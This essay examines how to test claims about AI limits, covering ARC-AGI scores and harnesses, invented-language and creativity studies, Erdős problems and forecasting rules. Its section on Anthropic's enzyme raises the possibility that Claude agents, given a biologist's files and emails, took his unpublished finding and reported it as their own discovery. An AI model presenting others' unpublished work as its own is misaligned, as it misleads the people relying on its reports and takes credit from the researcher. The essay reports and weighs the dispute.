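| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2020 | 1 | Best contest entry, a search through simple programs | about 20% |
| 2024 | 1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 2024 | 1 | Best contest entry, a model that trains further on each puzzle | 53.5% |
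| December 2024 | 1 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute |
| November 2025 | 2 | Best contest entry | 24% |
| Late 2025 | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31%, or 54% with an added harness |
| March 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the low scores on version 1 were taken to show that language models that had only been pre-trained could retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, but couldn't solve even elementary puzzles of a kind they hadn't seen, and that making them larger wouldn't change that. Scores rose from 0% to 5% in four years, which fitted this view.

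Then o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's reaction that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that purely pre-trained models still did badly in March 2026. The claim about purely pre-trained models has therefore held so far, but by the end of 2024 it was wrong to extend it to language models in general.

Three things could have produced o3's score. The first is reasoning about each puzzle on the spot, which would be generalisation. The second is targeted training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI had trained the system on the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant to teach the format, and the test puzzles had different rules, so the training can't have supplied the answers directly. But without a score for the same system before that training,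 nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it helped. The third is spending, which accounts for the last 12 points.

High scores on version 1 also don't require a generally capable system. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with only 7 million parameters that reached 45%. Another, with 76,000 parameters and no training before it was given each puzzle, reached 20%. Neither can do ordinary language tasks such as writing an email. If these scores measured general intelligence, the 7-million-parameter network would rank far above GPT-4o.

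### ARC-AGI-2 and practice on the format

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. People took about five minutes per puzzle on average, up from 30 seconds on the earlier version. Before the release, Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reported that o3 might score under 30% on it, while a smart person could exceed 95% without training. Later systems can't refute that forecast because it was only about o3, but the gap it described began to close quickly. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 per puzzle, with a harness that had the model repeatedly check and revise its answers.

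ARC Prize was partly sceptical of this progress. Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models show some real ability to adapt, but argue that the models' reasoning works only in areas their training covers well and where something can check the answers, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. A developer can also create practice for a benchmark like this one by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles would then be new, but of a kind very familiar from training.

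ARC Prize believes this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. It cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while working on a puzzle. ARC-AGI puzzles use those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had been exposed to ARC-AGI data, which has been public since 2019. It is much weaker evidence of practice on millions of invented puzzles, and it doesn't show how much any practice raised the model's score. Researchers could measure that by giving the model puzzles that need the same reasoning in an unfamiliar format.

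### ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to find the goal

ARC Prize changed the format more radically for version 3, which consists of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The designers avoided words, numbers and resemblances to existing video games. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, and they deliberately made the private games harder and gave them different mechanics.

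The scoring rewards efficiency. For each level a system completes,

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number a typical successful person took. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, so a player who completes only the first three can score at most 40%.

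The best score at release was 0.5%. A system that completed only the introductory level of every five-level game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as a person, would have scored the same. ARC Prize stopped each attempt at five times the human number of actions, so every completed level scored at least 4%. The 0.5% therefore can't mean that models completed most levels inefficiently.

ARC Prize says people "can solve 100%" of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The gap between models and people was still very large, but smaller than comparing 0.5% with 100% suggests.

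ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about the cause of the low scores. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributes them to weaknesses in exploring, revising hypotheses and planning as well as in reasoning. It also reports a test in which ARC Prize took harnesses that researchers had designed with three public games in mind and tried them on the others. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another, it scored 0% both times. ARC Prize concluded that models could read the grids and that the harness designers had supplied some of the intelligence, which didn't carry over to games they hadn't seen. This illustrates Chollet's distinction between a system and its developer.

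OpenAI thought it odd that a model that had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* could barely play these games, and mainly blamed the official harness for discarding the model's reasoning. This differs from the problem ARC Prize had found, because keeping the reasoning isn't a trick for particular games, and OpenAI uses the same setting in its ordinary products. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had predicted that the most general harness ideas would eventually become part of the models developers sell.

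On this point OpenAI's explanation is better supported, because changing the settings roughly tripled the score. Even then, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games. The earlier low scores came from both a poor harness and a real weakness in the models.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Astra's scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that keeps the model's reasoning, were published by ARC Prize on the same day. Each is the best result from six settings for how much the model reasons, and they come from different settings. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Adapter, so changing the harness raised the score by about 36 points. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Adapter, according to TNW.

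A better harness therefore explains most of the difference between Astra's two scores, but not the like-for-like rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. The remaining explanations for that rise are generalisation and targeted training.

The case for generalisation is fairly strong. The games were private and unlike the public ones. ARC Prize found that Astra kept notes, in a compact notation it had made up, on where objects were, what each control did and which steps should come next. With the Adapter at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even once systems could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. Instead, a model that understands a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

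Targeted training is harder to rule out. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had warned that developers could train models on large numbers of imitation games, and ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't report a check for this. When the benchmark came out in March, exploring a wordless grid game was arguably a new kind of task for language models. By September, developers had had access to 25 published games for months, so the private games may have been closer to new examples of a familiar task. The same score would support very different predictions about Astra's performance in an unfamiliar office or laboratory, depending on how new the task was to it.

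The result also shows how much claims about efficiency depend on the measure used. Astra used fewer actions than people, but the Adapter run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Counting actions also leaves out what a system learned before its first move. Chollet's definition also counts prior knowledge and experience, so a model that matched people on actions after vastly more training could still be a less efficient learner.

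In its launch announcement, OpenAI says Astra reached the top of the benchmark. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, which counts against any criticism that it has moved the goalposts. Chollet had also argued in 2019 that no single skill could demonstrate intelligence in a machine. People have to learn chess using general abilities, so a strong human player is probably intelligent, but a program may have no abilities except chess.

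### Altering familiar problems

Testers can study smaller differences by changing a problem that models already solve. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024). *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard et al., 2026) cites it as showing that strong results on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, can get worse when testers make controlled changes to the problems.

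Such drops usually support a narrower conclusion than the common one that models can't reason. Suppose a model gets 95% on the original problems and 85% after testers change the names and numbers. Some of its successes probably depended on familiar details, unless the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. Testers could check that by giving both sets to people. The model can't have got 85% by recalling the original answers, because those are now wrong. The result counts against both the claim that the model only memorises and the claim that it has fully mastered the mathematics.

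GSM-Symbolic tested models from 2024. A forecaster who uses it as evidence of a lasting limit would need to show that accuracy still drops when later models are given newly altered problems, since developers can train on altered problems too.

### Instructions for an invented language

Zimmerman and colleagues wanted to test a stronger version of the view that language models are "stochastic parrots". This version holds that superficial patterns, such as which words or symbols tend to occur together, explain everything a model writes. They invented language rules that require very unlikely text, and described the rules in plain English without any examples of the output. A model that relied only on familiar surface patterns should fail.

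The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama that had only been pre-trained, and Qwen with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering. Each produced 50 outputs for each of seven rules. The researchers also searched eight large training collections for distinctive strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one of these strings, and it appeared in unrelated contexts.

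One group of rules used letter pairs that are rare in English. The first prompt asked for an ordinary story. The second listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary story. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table shows the median share of the stories' letter pairs that came from the rare list, after the researchers removed the text around the stories.

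| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Seeing the pairs in the prompt therefore had only a small effect by itself. All the models except Llama used the pairs heavily when the instructions gave the pairs a role. Llama hardly used them in any condition, and its results for the second and third prompts were statistically indistinguishable.

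In another test, models had to add a verb ending in "-qw" to every main verb. Neighbouring verbs in ordinary English tend to be related, but when the prompt also asked for the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb, every model produced less similar pairs.

The two hardest tests required translation between invented systems, with about 15 constraints in one test and 17 in the other. In the first, an ending that marked the past tense in one system marked the future in the other, so copying it would reverse the meaning. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. That is a low standard, because a model could meet it partly by copying characters that the prompt shared with the answer.

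The second translation test removed this shortcut by requiring an answer that shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with thinking had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer and occasionally matched it exactly. GPT-4o had the next-best median, at 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had medians of zero.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions that depend on what an instruction means, and that this refutes the strong parrot view. They don't claim that models understand language as people do, or that the study demonstrates reasoning. Their conclusion is convincing within those limits. The strong parrot view covers everything a model writes, so one clear exception is enough to refute it, and it is hard to see how word patterns alone could produce an exact translation under 17 unfamiliar constraints. The story results are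 weaker support, because the prompts differed in more than the role of the letter pairs.

The study is weaker evidence about new kinds of task. Tense endings, word order and possession are all familiar, so the invented languages are mostly new combinations of known parts. Performance fell sharply as the required symbols became less familiar, which suggests that it depends heavily on surface patterns.

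The comparison between Qwen's two modes is the most useful result for a forecaster. Qwen already had enough training to carry meaning into unfamiliar symbols some of the time, but it needed to reason before it answered. Without thinking, it did no better than GPT-4o on the hardest translation, and someone who had tested only that mode might have concluded that language models lack this ability.

### When a failure predicts a limit

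These cases suggest that before using a failure to predict a limit, a forecaster has to state which difference from training caused it. Claude Opus 4.6's 0.5% score could have come from the unfamiliar games, the missing instructions or a harness that discarded its reasoning, and each cause would lead to a different forecast. Testers can separate these causes by changing one at a time, as OpenAI did with the harness.

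The other is that more training or scale won't remove the failure, with some reason to think so. Suppose developers train models on games with many mechanics but leave out every game in which an object's effect depends on what happened several moves earlier. If success on the omitted games stays at 2% as they increase training a hundredfold, while success on other new games rises from 20% to 90%, that would be evidence of a limit for models trained this way. If success on the omitted games rises too, or jumps once they add a few such games to the training data, the failure came from a gap in that data.

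The claim about purely pre-trained models on ARC-AGI-1 comes close to meeting both conditions. It specified the difference, which is that the model has to work out a rule on the spot from a few examples, and it predicted that larger models of the same kind wouldn't overcome this. But it applied only to models that answer without further reasoning or training on the task, and developers overcame the limit by building a different kind of model.

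The later claim that models' reasoning is bound to their knowledge is harder to test. Astra succeeded on games built to need almost no knowledge, but defenders of the claim could reply that its training might have covered similar games. If they do, they need to say in advance which tasks the training doesn't cover. Otherwise they can explain any result afterwards by saying that the training did or didn't cover the task.

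## Creativity: novelty, value and the test of new discoveries

Coping with something unfamiliar is different from coming up with something new and worthwhile. Someone could accept that GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and still say that it isn't creative, because people had invented the games. Franceschelli and Musolesi's *On the Creativity of AI Agents* gives a standard definition from psychology, in which a creative idea or product must be both original and effective, where "effective" means useful or appropriate. A railway timetable with random departure times would be original, but it wouldn't be creative because nobody could use it. A copy of last year's timetable wouldn't be creative either, even if it were useful.

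Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who wrote about creativity in people and computers, added that a creative idea has to be surprising. Most patent laws similarly require an invention to be useful, new and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field.

### Boden's distinctions

Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that no one has had before. A pupil who works out on her own that the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees has had only the first kind of idea, because the result has been known for more than two thousand years.

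To show that an idea was new to a language model, researchers have to rule out that it appeared in the model's training data or prompt. Searching the training data for matching words can't fully rule this out, since a model can paraphrase. To show that the idea is also new to history, experts have to look for earlier versions and find none. The two kinds of novelty often overlap for a model trained on much of what people have published, because an idea missing from its training data is often one that nobody has published, though somebody may have had it.

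Boden also describes three ways of arriving at a new idea. One, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a railway first borrowed the airlines' practice of charging more for busy departures. The evidence for it is that both parts already existed, nobody had joined them, and the result works.

Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules. A planner might fit thirteen trains an hour onto a line where everyone thought twelve was the maximum, without breaking any safety rule. This kind of creativity is the easiest to verify, since anyone can check the new timetable against the rules. A proof of an open mathematical problem can be checked in a similar way.

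Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, which makes previously inconceivable ideas possible. The planner might abolish departure times and send a train whenever enough passengers are waiting. This would be a terrible timetable by the usual standards, which assume that trains leave at set times. People would have to adopt a new standard and run the railway this way for a while to find out whether the idea was any good.

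This makes transformational creativity the hardest kind to recognise at the time. Most proposals to break the rules deserve rejection, and the good ones look much like the bad ones at first. Around 1830, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky published geometries that dropped one of Euclid's assumptions. Most mathematicians paid little attention for decades, so a panel of experts in 1835 would probably have rated these geometries poorly.

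Franceschelli and Musolesi think that AI agents already produce combinational and exploratory work but can't produce transformational work. They credit agents with results such as a new formula in theoretical physics, which GPT-5.2 found by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions. They argue that a language model generates probable continuations of human text, so it can reach the edges of a field but won't go beyond them, and that any new tools it writes for itself come from the same probabilities.

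This argument is weaker than it looks. Human texts describe many cases of people dropping an old assumption, so a model can propose dropping one and still be producing a probable continuation. Franceschelli and Musolesi also allow an exception for models whose later training has moved them away from the human pattern, and much recent training rewards results regardless of how people would have reached them.

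They also have no test result to support the claim, and they call testing for transformational creativity "an open, and potentially unsolvable, problem". One existing method trains a system on examples with n dimensions and tests it in a space with n + 1. For example, a system trained only on flat maps might have to work out how hills affect distances. But somebody has to invent the extra dimension for each new subject, which takes the same kind of creativity that the test is meant to detect. Franceschelli and Musolesi would instead wait for a result such as a new programming paradigm or an unprecedented artistic style.

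### Uses for a brick, and stories without a name on them

The best-known creativity tests for people measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, people have a few minutes to list uses for an object such as a brick. Testers count the answers and the categories they belong to, and treat an answer as original if few other people gave it.

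Suppose one person in a hundred suggests grinding the brick into pigment, and a model suggests it in 60 of 100 attempts. Compared with the human answers, the model's answer counts as original every time, although it is quite predictable for that model. The test is also decades old, so its standard objects and many of the answers are probably in the training data. Nobody checks whether the suggestions would work. Even if people who do well on the test tend to do creative work later, that link need not hold for a model, which may produce long lists easily for some other reason.

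Blind ratings of stories take more account of value, because judges score each story for quality as well as originality. The judges aren't told which stories were written by people and which by models, so that they don't mark a story down because a machine wrote it. But they can compare a story only with what they have read, so a plot from an obscure novel may seem original to them. A judge who reads only one of a model's stories also won't notice if the model keeps reusing the same idea, such as a lonely lighthouse keeper.

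The choice of judges matters too. Franceschelli and Musolesi list the judges' expertise as one reason researchers disagree about whether models are creative. They also report that the creativity of a model's output correlates strongly with the creativity of the prompt. A good story may therefore owe a lot to the person who wrote the prompt, and rating the story alone does not separate that person's contribution from the model's.

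### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

Research ideas are a better subject for this kind of test because people can carry them out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Some wrote research ideas, and some reviewed ideas by people and by an AI system without knowing which were which. The AI system looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers rated its ideas more novel than the experts' ideas (p < 0.05) and slightly less feasible.

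In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea written by either an expert or the AI system. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. The table shows how average scores on a ten-point scale changed from the proposal to the finished project, as reported in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

| Rating | AI ideas | Human ideas |
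|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

After researchers tried the ideas, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings. For expected effectiveness, the AI ideas scored 6.00 as proposals and the human ideas 4.83, but after testing the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The ranking reversed on many of the ratings. However, the human ideas' final lead on effectiveness was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that the AI system's advantage disappeared.

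Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how its experiments will turn out, whereas reviewers of a finished project can see the results. Part of the drop may also come from how the AI system chose its ideas. Unlike the human experts, it had thousands to choose from and picked the ones that looked best on paper, which favours ideas that look better than they are.

The first study's novelty ratings would therefore have been a poor basis for predicting that AI was about to outdo researchers. The second study is also a poor basis for predicting a lasting limit on AI, because it covered 43 projects in one field and used language models from 2024.

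Both studies also rated ideas one at a time, which could miss a system whose ideas each seem new but keep returning to the same few themes. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the range of a model's ideas with the range of ideas in published papers. It also cites evidence that language models give novelty less weight than experts do when reviewing papers, so replacing the human judges with a model would be risky.

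### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved problem is the strongest test of a product, because a solution nobody knew can't have been in the training data. FrontierMath Tier 4 lacked this advantage because its problems already had known solutions.

Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026 for FrontierMath Erdős. The benchmark deals with value through his condition, quoted by Epoch AI, that a solution by a person would be "worthy of a paper in a high-level journal". The choice is one mathematician's opinion, but he made it before any system had tried the test.

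According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by solving two problems. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Four other models solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied harnesses, and the number of problems it solved rose from two to five. Astra solved the original two in every attempt, six for one and four for the other. It solved a third problem in two of four attempts, and each of the last two in one of three. These attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI doesn't count the extra solutions towards the score, because the conditions weren't the same for every problem.

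Astra made between two and five attempts at most of the remaining problems. If it has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Astra may therefore already be able to solve some of the other 63.

The benchmark is harder than ordinary mathematics in one way, because the model has to write its proof in Lean, the proof-checking system. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's questions, the unit distance problem, its proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

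The task is easier in one respect, because Erdős had already asked the question and somebody had written it out precisely. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Einstein and Infeld's view that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. In Boden's terms, solving such a problem shows exploration of an accepted set of rules. A proof could also contain a method that changes its field, but Lean can't detect that. Mathematicians had not yet had time to study Astra's five solutions when Epoch AI announced the results.

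First Proof, a challenge by a team of mathematicians, tried to test originality more directly. One of them, Mohammed Abouzaid, told Scientific American that they wanted problems that needed more than "a mash-up of standard techniques". In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that all the models together solved perhaps eight problems in the first round, while producing "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". If the team was right that the problems needed more than standard techniques, the successes count against the claim that models only remix. But the garbage reduces the models' value, because an expert who has to read a thousand wrong pages to find a right one may be better off without the model.

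### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. If each family contained the solution to one problem, the model would have solved about 9% of the problems. But some families contain only partial progress, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

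The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in theoretical computer science. Another claim is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, which would be a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

Outside experts have confirmed little of this so far. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after somebody found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. Three withdrawals out of 722 don't indicate a low error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the manuscripts. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Those checks are strong evidence that the formal argument is correct, but they don't show that the formal statement matches the original problem, or that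 the result is new or important.

The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that they called publication the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the work and connect it to existing mathematics.

If there is one main result per family, 42% is about 156 results. Even if only a tenth of those turn out to be new and correctly stated, a language model has made more than a dozen additions to mathematics, which would refute the claim that such models never produce new results.

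How far the model worked alone is less certain. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that some results, including the one on the zeta function, departed from the usual procedure, and that a person also edited the zeta function result for readability.

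### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme

A dispute in biology shows why the instructions matter. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists.

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that Anthropic told about 950 Claude agents to search public DNA databases for interesting, uncharacterised reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours the agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems down to 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats near the gene for one of the enzymes. It recognised that this resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing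 tool, and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Scientists had already identified the enzyme, so the claimed discovery was the arrangement around it.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists did all the laboratory work and that nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Other scientists had not reviewed Anthropic's paper when the company announced the discovery.

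Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had found the same sequences in 2022 but had not yet published them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre says Claude had access to his thesis draft, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He also denies that the system resembles CRISPR.

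Mestre admits that he has no proof that Claude got the idea from his files. He suggests that Anthropic may have used his data, which he thinks less likely, or that its scientists may already have known about the sequences and steered the agents towards them.

If Anthropic's account is right, the finding was new to Claude and to the published literature, although Mestre had found it first. If Claude learned of it from his files, it recalled his unpublished idea. If the scientists steered the agents, people did much of the creative work. The enzyme and its repeats are the same in all three cases, so studying them more closely can't settle who deserves the credit.

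The full instructions, the files that the agents could open and a search of the training data would help settle the dispute. Researchers could also give a model from before the announcement the same DNA sequences and ask it only to report anything odd. If it flagged the repeats about as often as it did when given Anthropic's instructions, those instructions probably didn't contain the discovery. The dispute matters much more for predicting what Claude will find alone than for predicting what biologists will find with its help.

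### Training a model on the past

To control what a system knows, testers can train it only on texts from before a discovery, then see whether it reaches the discovery. For general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, they might use texts only up to the end of 1911. This test is especially useful for transformational creativity, because people already know which changes to the rules turned out well and don't have to wait decades to find out.

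In December 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models for historical research, the earliest of which has a training data cut-off of 1913. Each model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 80 billion tokens, whereas large modern models are trained on more than ten trillion. If a model this small failed to produce general relativity, it would most likely be because it was bad at physics overall.

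Testers could check whether the model can use the finished theory by explaining it and asking the model to solve textbook exercises. If the model can't, its failure to invent the theory is no evidence about its creativity. Smaller discoveries from just after the model's training cut-off would also make a fairer test than one of the greatest in history.

A more practical version of the test is to check whether a present-day model can produce results newer than its training data, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* does. The model then has plenty of text to learn from, but most recent results are modest, so this is a weaker test of whether a model can make discoveries that change the rules.

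Leakage can spoil either version. A library may have dated a 1950 reprint to 1890, or a modern editor may have added footnotes to an old book. Developers may also use examples written by a modern model to teach the historical model to answer questions. Testers can detect large leaks by asking about later events, such as who won the First World War. A single page about curved spacetime would be much harder to find and might be enough to produce a false success. With recent results, the leak could be an early draft or a recorded talk.

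The prompt can give away the discovery too. A tester who asks whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time has supplied the main idea. Asking the model to explain the slow drift in Mercury's orbit is also a large hint, because physicists in 1911 had many unexplained observations and didn't know that this one needed a new theory of gravity. A fairer test would mix Mercury's orbit with puzzles that turned out to be measurement errors and let the model decide which to pursue.

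A tester can also give the model hints after it has answered, by picking out the right answer. Suppose the model has one chance in a thousand of proposing the right theory on each attempt. Over a thousand attempts, it has about a 63% chance of proposing that theory at least once, and a tester who knows the answer will spot it. A physicist in 1911 given the same thousand theories would have had no way to tell which was right. The model should therefore have to submit one theory, with its reasons for choosing it.

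One clean success would show that a language model can make a discovery of this kind. A failure would be much weaker evidence that models can't, even for a large model with no leaks in its training data, because the test counts only the change that people happened to make. A model that found a different but equally good change might score nothing.

### Creative products without a creative person

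All these tests judge what a system produces. Many people object that a product isn't creative if nothing behind it had an intention or understood what it was doing. Franceschelli and Musolesi call creativity in the product "functionalist", and creativity in the process, the person and their surroundings "ontological". They think AI agents have some functionalist creativity but lack important parts of the ontological kind.

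They do credit agents with part of the process, since an agent can propose an answer, evaluate it and try again, much as psychologists describe people doing. But they say that agents have no interest of their own in a task, don't keep learning from experience after training, and have neither intentions nor a personality. They connect all these gaps to a lack of consciousness. They say intelligence may be enough to do something creative, but being creative also requires sentience under the stricter philosophical definitions.

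This view could well be right about what "creativity" should mean. It fits how people talk about nature, a comparison Franceschelli and Musolesi make themselves. A shell can be beautiful, new and surprising, but hardly anyone calls the process that made it creative.

But no prediction about future output follows from this objection, or from Sarkar's argument about makers and audiences. If two systems wrote the same proofs, one with intentions and understanding and one without, only the first would count as creative under the objection, yet a forecaster would expect the same proofs from both.

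A defender can reply that the missing qualities will eventually affect the output, which is a reasonable but different claim that testers can check. A mathematician who works through a hundred related problems would probably do better on the last ten than on the first ten. If agents don't learn from experience, they should show no such improvement unless their harness keeps notes.

If agents have no interests of their own, they may be bad at choosing what to work on. The FrontierMath Erdős results are almost no evidence about this, since Erdős posed the problems and Bloom selected them. Testers could ask a model and a group of mathematicians for ten new research questions each, then mix the questions and publish them without names. Five years later, they could count how many from each source had led to work that other mathematicians used.

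## What a forecaster must specify to make a claim about AI limits testable

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that progress would level off before 2026 unless developers found a new architecture that worked at scale. This prediction is more useful than most claims about AI's limits because it has a date. But it doesn't name the measure that would stop rising, and the exception could cover almost any new technique. Time horizons kept growing in 2026, yet the commenter could still claim to be right by counting some improvement in AI agents as the exception.

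To make a forecast that can be shown wrong on a known date, the forecaster must write down several more details before anyone knows the result.

### The terms to settle in advance

Forecasters often don't specify what kind of system they mean, including whether it is allowed to reason at length, use tools or train further. These details can determine whether a claim turns out to be true. For example, the claim that language models couldn't solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles held for purely pre-trained models but failed for reasoning models.

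*What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, shows how detailed the rules of a testable forecast may need to be. The rules allow any tools or harness that give the system no systematic advantage over human mathematicians. A model can't submit several answers and keep whichever the grader accepts, because mathematicians usually have to commit to one.

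The forecaster also has to name the tasks or a rule for choosing them. Otherwise a sceptic can wait to see what AI does well and then pick different tasks. A fixed benchmark is easy to check, but developers can train for it. A sampling rule, such as "fifty faults drawn at random from those reported in public software projects during the week of the test", produces tasks that no developer could have prepared for individually.

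A forecast with a clear date is still hard to test if it lacks a clear threshold. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet against him in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. *2025 in AI predictions* later judged a similar claim by Musk mostly false but hard to evaluate, because AI is much better at some things than others.

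The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much clearer threshold for artificial general intelligence. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

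The resource limit in that last condition can decide the result. GPT-6 Astra solved two Erdős problems under the benchmark's limits and five when Epoch AI allowed larger budgets and more attempts. A forecast that it would solve no more than three would have been right under the benchmark's limits and wrong under the looser ones.

Manifold's rules tie a model's budget to what people would charge for the same work. Suppose mathematicians would charge $1,000 to solve the first of ten problems, $2,000 for the second, and so on up to $10,000. A model that solves half of them can spend $40,000, which is the combined cost of the five cheapest problems ($15,000) plus $5,000 for each of the five it fails. This stops a developer from getting a high score by spending more than anyone would pay for the work.

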